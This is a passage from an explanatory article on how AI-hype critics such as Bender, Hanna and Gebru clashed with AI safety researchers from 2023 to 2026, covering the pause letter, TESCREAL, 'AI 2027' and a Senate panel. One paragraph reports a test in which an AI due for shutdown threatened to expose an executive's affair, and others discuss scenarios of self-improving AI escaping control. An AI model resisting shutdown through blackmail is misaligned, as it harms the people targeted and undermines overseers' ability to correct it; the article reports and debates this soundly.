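The podcast's hosts responded to AI mathematics mainly by questioning the companies' conduct. In August 2026 they listed an article in which experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its mathematical work, and another, as a "palate cleanser", about mathematicians hitting back. In September, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) cited a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster on what the hosts called OpenAI's attempt to take credit for Buckmaster's work. It also cited Bender's debate with Bubeck. Live Science's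 *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up a method for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, after hearing of unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work.

The question of who deserves credit is serious, but it doesn't support doubts that AI can do mathematics. Buckmaster's own work on the problem, including the proof released with Alpöge in November, used AI heavily. DAIR's show notes don't list the Unique Games result among the references for the two episodes that the hosts recorded between the Unique Games announcement and the Riemann proof.

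By then some potential allies had rejected the phrase "stochastic parrots". Daron Acemoglu, an economist who shared the Nobel Prize in 2024 and has warned about AI for years, said you must "have your head in the sand" to believe it describes current models. In the same interview, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he complained that part of the left rejects any argument that AI has capabilities, and he was just as impatient with people who assume that everything will work out. The hosts of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 listed these remarks under "Fresh AI Hell" in *Sports Are About Bodies, Not Bots* (2026) and linked to Fortune's Bluesky post about them.

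Others object that the phrase "stochastic parrot" described an earlier kind of system. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that it dates from a time when models mostly just predicted the next piece of text and further training for particular tasks was just beginning. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and fellow critic of AI, announced on Bluesky that "stochastic flocks" was a preferable term for AI agents. The post went viral, and Salvaggio answered the resulting argument in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, because Bluesky's short replies left too little room. Salvaggio (2026) notes that Bender and Mitchell both published updates on the phrase in 2026; the title of Mitchell's begins "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot".

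### Work, power and harm

When *The AI Con* came out, good evidence supported its doubts about AI at work. WFMU's notes for the authors' interview link to a Futurism article on a study of 25,000 workers. AI users in the study saved an average of 3% of their time, and only 3% to 7% of that gain reached their pay. In December 2025, Hanna and Bender went further in a Japanese article for *WIRED*, listed in Bender's *Media* under a title predicting that productivity gains from AI will prove an illusion.

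In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% on the same index for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The 2025 score fits the book's picture of executives threatening people with a machine that can't do their work, but the 2026 score doesn't, at least for self-contained projects like these. The model still fell short on most of them.

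This changes the argument about layoffs. In August 2026 the hosts said that chief executives who blame "AI innovation" for job cuts are distracting people from discrimination and the spread of gig work. Some probably are, but in 2026 it is harder to assume so without looking at the particular company. AI may also be able to do a job without being widely used for it. Acemoglu saw little evidence of wide use outside coding, and said employment in customer service had barely changed.

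The claims about power need much less revision. A studio could use a good AI script to cut a writer's pay more easily than a bad one, and a more accurate surveillance system may give an employer more control over staff. Like Bender and Hanna, Acemoglu wants to limit the dominance of large technology companies and give workers a stronger voice, but he rejects their view of what the models can do. MIT quotes him calling it "a losing proposition" to market AI agents as replacements for people, because he thinks companies should design them to improve what people can do.

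Some critics have already rebuilt their case on this basis. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) argue that the question is what kind of work language models do and at whose expense, rather than whether they work. They still use "parrot" to describe how the models work, but criticise both those who use the word merely to dismiss AI and those who soften their criticism whenever the models improve.

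The evidence on harm is more mixed. The podcast's 2026 references include examples of prosecutors in Nevada County who put AI errors into criminal cases and patients who blamed a Medicare AI programme for leaving them in pain. Better models may make fewer such errors, but they won't by themselves give defendants or patients a way to contest them. A list of failures can't establish whether the tools do more harm than good in courts or hospitals, because that requires a comparison with what happened there before.

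## Relations with AI safety researchers, 2023 to 2026

AI safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Like Bender, Hanna and Gebru, many of them distrust the companies building it. But these three critics think that warnings about superhuman machines are themselves a kind of hype, because such warnings make ordinary products seem more powerful than they are. They were already arguing this in March 2023, when Twitter was still one of the main places to do it.

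### The letter calling for a pause

That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), including Elon Musk. His foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support, which annoyed the people who wrote the paper.

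Bender and Gebru criticised the letter on Twitter. Bender called some of its questions "unhinged #AIhype" and said they helped the companies sell their products. Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied in the same article that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

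On 31 March the four researchers listed on "Stochastic Parrots" published a joint reply through DAIR. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, and pointed out that "Stochastic Parrots" had proposed these in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed the useful parts (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They blamed the harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices (DAIR, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*).

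They also blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms, according to *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*. Longtermists believe we should give great weight to how our actions affect the very distant future. The philosopher Émile Torres, quoted in *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* (2023), says they think in millions, billions and even trillions of years. On that scale, preventing human extinction can seem more important than almost anything happening today.

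The two sides disagreed more about the problem than about policy. Besides the pause, the letter called for new regulators, independent audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI, and the critics could have supported most of that. They objected mainly to the idea that the danger came from the AI systems themselves.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) complained that the statement drew attention away from propaganda and bias, and that a risk can affect a whole society without being existential. The organisers replied that different AI risks often have the same solutions. They cited a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, to make developers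 legally liable for harms their systems cause. By the end of that year, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* was describing an "identity-based conflict" between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres made the critics' fullest case against the other side's beliefs in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are mostly visions of using technology to exceed human limits. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to reasoning better, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time.

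Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and ideas, and that people from them started or financed much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can. They trace the movements' interest in ranking and improving intelligence to twentieth-century eugenics, and say the pursuit of AGI repeats some of the harms of eugenics, including discrimination and the concentration of power. Critics had made the same connection soon after the pause letter, as Popular Science reported in *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*.

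The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers normally test a product against its intended use. A system meant to do everything has no specific use to test against, so nobody can write an adequate set of safety tests for it. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems with narrow, well-defined purposes.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the TESCREAL label in 2023, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and saying it grouped together philosophies that contradict each other. In "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (2024), Ozy Brennan objected that Gebru and Torres treat the movements as a single bloc and take philosophers' thought experiments out of context. Neither reply came from a neutral party, since Hughes and Sennesh wrote for a transhumanist institute and Brennan's article appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

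The objection about grouping is a good one, because the label covers both people racing to build superintelligence and people trying to get governments to ban it, so it can't explain why they disagree. The history of an idea also doesn't show whether it is true. The engineering argument is much stronger, and many safety researchers would accept it because they also worry that nobody knows how to test such systems adequately.

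### "Boosters", "doomers" and "AI 2027"

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that people who promote AI ("boosters") and people who fear it ("doomers") both expect enormously powerful AI, and differ mainly over whether it will save humanity or destroy it. One of their examples is a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer asked participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to catastrophe. Bender and Hanna are broadly right that the two groups share this premise, but that doesn't refute either one. People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about what to do, and the forecast needs to be checked separately.

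The hosts did try to check one such forecast. On 21 April 2025, three weeks before the American release, Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, went through "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors had published that month. "AI 2027" describes an American company that uses AI to speed up AI research until its systems surpass people at everything, and then lets readers choose between two endings. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had invited readers to disagree publicly, so that everyone could see later who had been right. Hanna replied, "I don't wanna debate you, bro", and Bender said they would ridicule the authors instead. They did so without a guest to defend the scenario.

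Bender and Hanna's best criticisms concerned politics. The scenario includes a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington. Hanna, who studies protest, said that people march about jobs and the economy rather than against a technology itself, and that 10,000 is a small crowd for that city. A listener noticed that the word "union" never appears in the scenario. Bender and Hanna also criticised the scenario's treatment of China, which appears mostly in connection with spies and stolen models.

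They were less careful about the technical claims. Hanna seems to have mistaken FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, for an AI model that had written part of it. Bender read out several predictions, including one that AI agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which they fix real software problems. No model reached that score by then, but on the podcast a year later, Hanna quoted a figure of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the predicted score was realistic even though the date was too early.

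The most important disagreement was over a footnote. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that readers who doubt AI can understand anything may replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands", because the story works either way. Bender replied that the difference matters, since people who believe a machine understands will trust its output too much. She is right about that risk, but the scenario is about what happens when software controls computers and laboratories. There, the software's behaviour matters more than whether it understands anything, so her argument about meaning, even if correct, doesn't show that such a system would be safe.

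### The reply about capability

Safety researchers have also answered that AI has improved faster than sceptics said it would. The critics encountered this argument in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI with Tegmark, the researcher David Krueger and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Krueger said that people had been predicting progress would stall throughout his dozen years in the field. He said AI could already do half the things they called impossible, and did the other half within a year.

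On 4 May, Bender and Hanna (2026), joined by the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, played clips of the panel and paused them to object in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. Hanna said that high scores on tests such as SWE-bench don't show that a system can do real work, and Bender added that the answers might have been in its training data. Both are reasonable objections to that test, but they don't explain the proofs of long-open mathematical problems that followed in the autumn. When Krueger said that leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code, Hanna called it "bullshit", but by the end of 2026 AI was writing most of their code.

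Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years, and that human extinction would then be the most likely outcome. Fast progress makes the first claim more plausible, but Krueger's record on progress doesn't establish the second, which needs a separate argument about what goals such systems would have and whether people could stop them. The panel was divided. Zeng thought a superintelligence might turn out to be altruistic, and hoped people would set it a better example.

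Tegmark cited as evidence an experiment in which an AI that was due to be shut down found emails about an executive's affair and threatened to expose it. Bender described this as interactive fiction written with Anthropic's Claude. The company was indeed invented, and the test was designed to put the model under pressure, both of which Tegmark's short account left out. But if the same model controlled a real email account, it could send the same message, and its fictional origin wouldn't matter to the recipient.

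Maréchal objected that Sanders and the others treated the machine as the source of the danger and ignored the responsibility of the people who build and sell it. Nobody discusses nuclear weapons as though the bombs make decisions, she said. Her objection is unfair to Krueger, who had said that AI companies are deliberately designing systems to act without human oversight. Bender noticed that Krueger seemed to be holding the companies to account, but took this as a reason Sanders had been persuaded.

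### Consciousness and the Democrats

Later in 2026 the argument extended to AI consciousness. In May, Gebru told a Guardian columnist that people who describe AI systems as conscious are "actually doing marketing for these companies", and gave Anthropic's image as a benevolent safety company as an example. Tafani passed the remarks on to a mailing list in *when you talk about these systems as conscious*. Companies may well profit from such talk, but that isn't evidence about whether any AI is conscious.

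That summer William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, published an article in the Guardian headed "Could AI be conscious?" Bender responded in a thread on Bluesky. On 3 August Bender and Hanna discussed the article on the podcast and listed her thread beneath the episode. They linked to no reply from MacAskill, and he and Bender apparently never discussed the article with each other.

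In a similar episode on 16 November 2026, the hosts discussed an article about Democrats' plans on AI safety for the 2028 election and an Anthropic post called "When AI Builds Itself". According to DAIR's description of the episode, voters had just rejected data centres and politicians who promoted AI, yet leading Democrats were deepening their ties with the industry and with "AI safety" grifters. The hosts had no safety researcher as a guest, and their references include no response from one.

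### Whether different platforms keep them apart

Some safety researchers have Bluesky accounts, and the podcast still lists Hanna's X account, so the two groups could argue directly on either network. Blocklists may prevent some of these arguments on Bluesky, but they can't be why the quarrel was already bitter in 2023, when everyone involved could still use Twitter.

Two people on a fellowship about AI and human reasoning did an exploratory analysis of X. One of them started with about 50 accounts known for discussing AI, found more through the accounts they followed, and collected 400,000 posts from about 740 accounts. An AI model summarised each person's views, and he sorted the summaries into five camps: cautious builders of safety institutions, people who expect catastrophe by default, people who want to build AGI quickly, supporters of open-source AI, and "Paradigm Skeptics". Much like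 the AI-hype critics, the last camp doubts that current models will lead to AGI and wants more attention for present harms. So not all sceptics had left X, or at least not all had deleted their posts. But the method favours people followed by the original 50 and their contacts, and it doesn't show whether the camps talk to each other.

His colleague compared Bluesky with Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, as rough stand-ins for the American left and right. This second analysis began with about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social. GPT-5 then extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each network and rated their attitude to AI. According to the text of the analysis, 64% of Bluesky claims were "very negative", compared with 15% on Truth Social. A commenter read the graph as showing that 64% of Bluesky claims were "somewhat negative" and only 15% "very negative",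 with a larger very negative share on Truth Social. One of the pair promised to pass this on, and another reply described the work as fairly low-effort.

On both readings, Bluesky posts are mostly negative about AI, and the analyst struggled to find any that clearly presented it as a force for good. That doesn't show that Bluesky users are hostile to safety researchers in particular, since a user who warns that AI will kill everyone is just as negative about it as one who complains that it steals from artists.

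The groups differ more clearly in how they argue. Bender and Hanna answer safety researchers mainly on their own show, where their mockery entertains regular listeners but gives the people they criticise little reason to reply.

### Common ground and joint statements

The groups' practical concerns overlap most on handing control to software. In March 2025 Mitchell was a guest on an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The episode's references included her paper with three colleagues, "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed", which argues that the risks grow as people give up more control. Hanna said much the same about Krueger's warning, describing the danger as a matter of "the type of control you ceded", a point Krueger could accept while still expecting superintelligence.

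Critics and safety researchers agree on some of the tools for holding AI companies accountable, but not on whom to work with. SB 1047, a California bill that many safety researchers supported, would have required outside audits of the largest AI developers. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Hanna complained that attention to the bill had "foreclosed" other laws, such as those on discrimination, labour protection and data transparency. The governor signed a law on training data transparency the same month he vetoed SB 1047, though the bill may have taken up time and attention.

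Maréchal told the hosts that progressives in Washington often suggest an alliance with effective altruists, because the same policies would address both present harms and existential risk. She thought this was impossible because, in her view, the existential risk is made up. That doesn't follow, since an audit can uncover discrimination even if some of the people who voted for it were worried about extinction. Her concern about money is stronger. Effective altruists were funding congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, and a smaller partner might have little say over the alliance's priorities.

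Opposition to data centres is another possible point of agreement, although the critics' reasons are mostly local. They object to pollution, water use and higher electricity bills, while a safety researcher might want fewer data centres to slow AI down. Sanders raised data centres and jobs as well as extinction. In its newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 applauded his concern for workers but asked him to stop taking cues from "AI Doomers like Hinton", meaning Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns that AI could escape human control.

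Tegmark was pleased to have support ranging from Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Bannon and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak both signed a statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until doing so had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The critics also want the public to have more say over AI, but Bender, who is unlikely to have signed, suggested in an episode released by DAIR that the institute was "probably feeling a little bit neglected by the media".

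On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Gebru had scorned Anthropic's safety image six months earlier, so she might agree with that description. But the organisers' main complaint was that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI, which Bender and Hanna regard as science fiction. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. It is unclear whether any of the AI-hype critics also signed.
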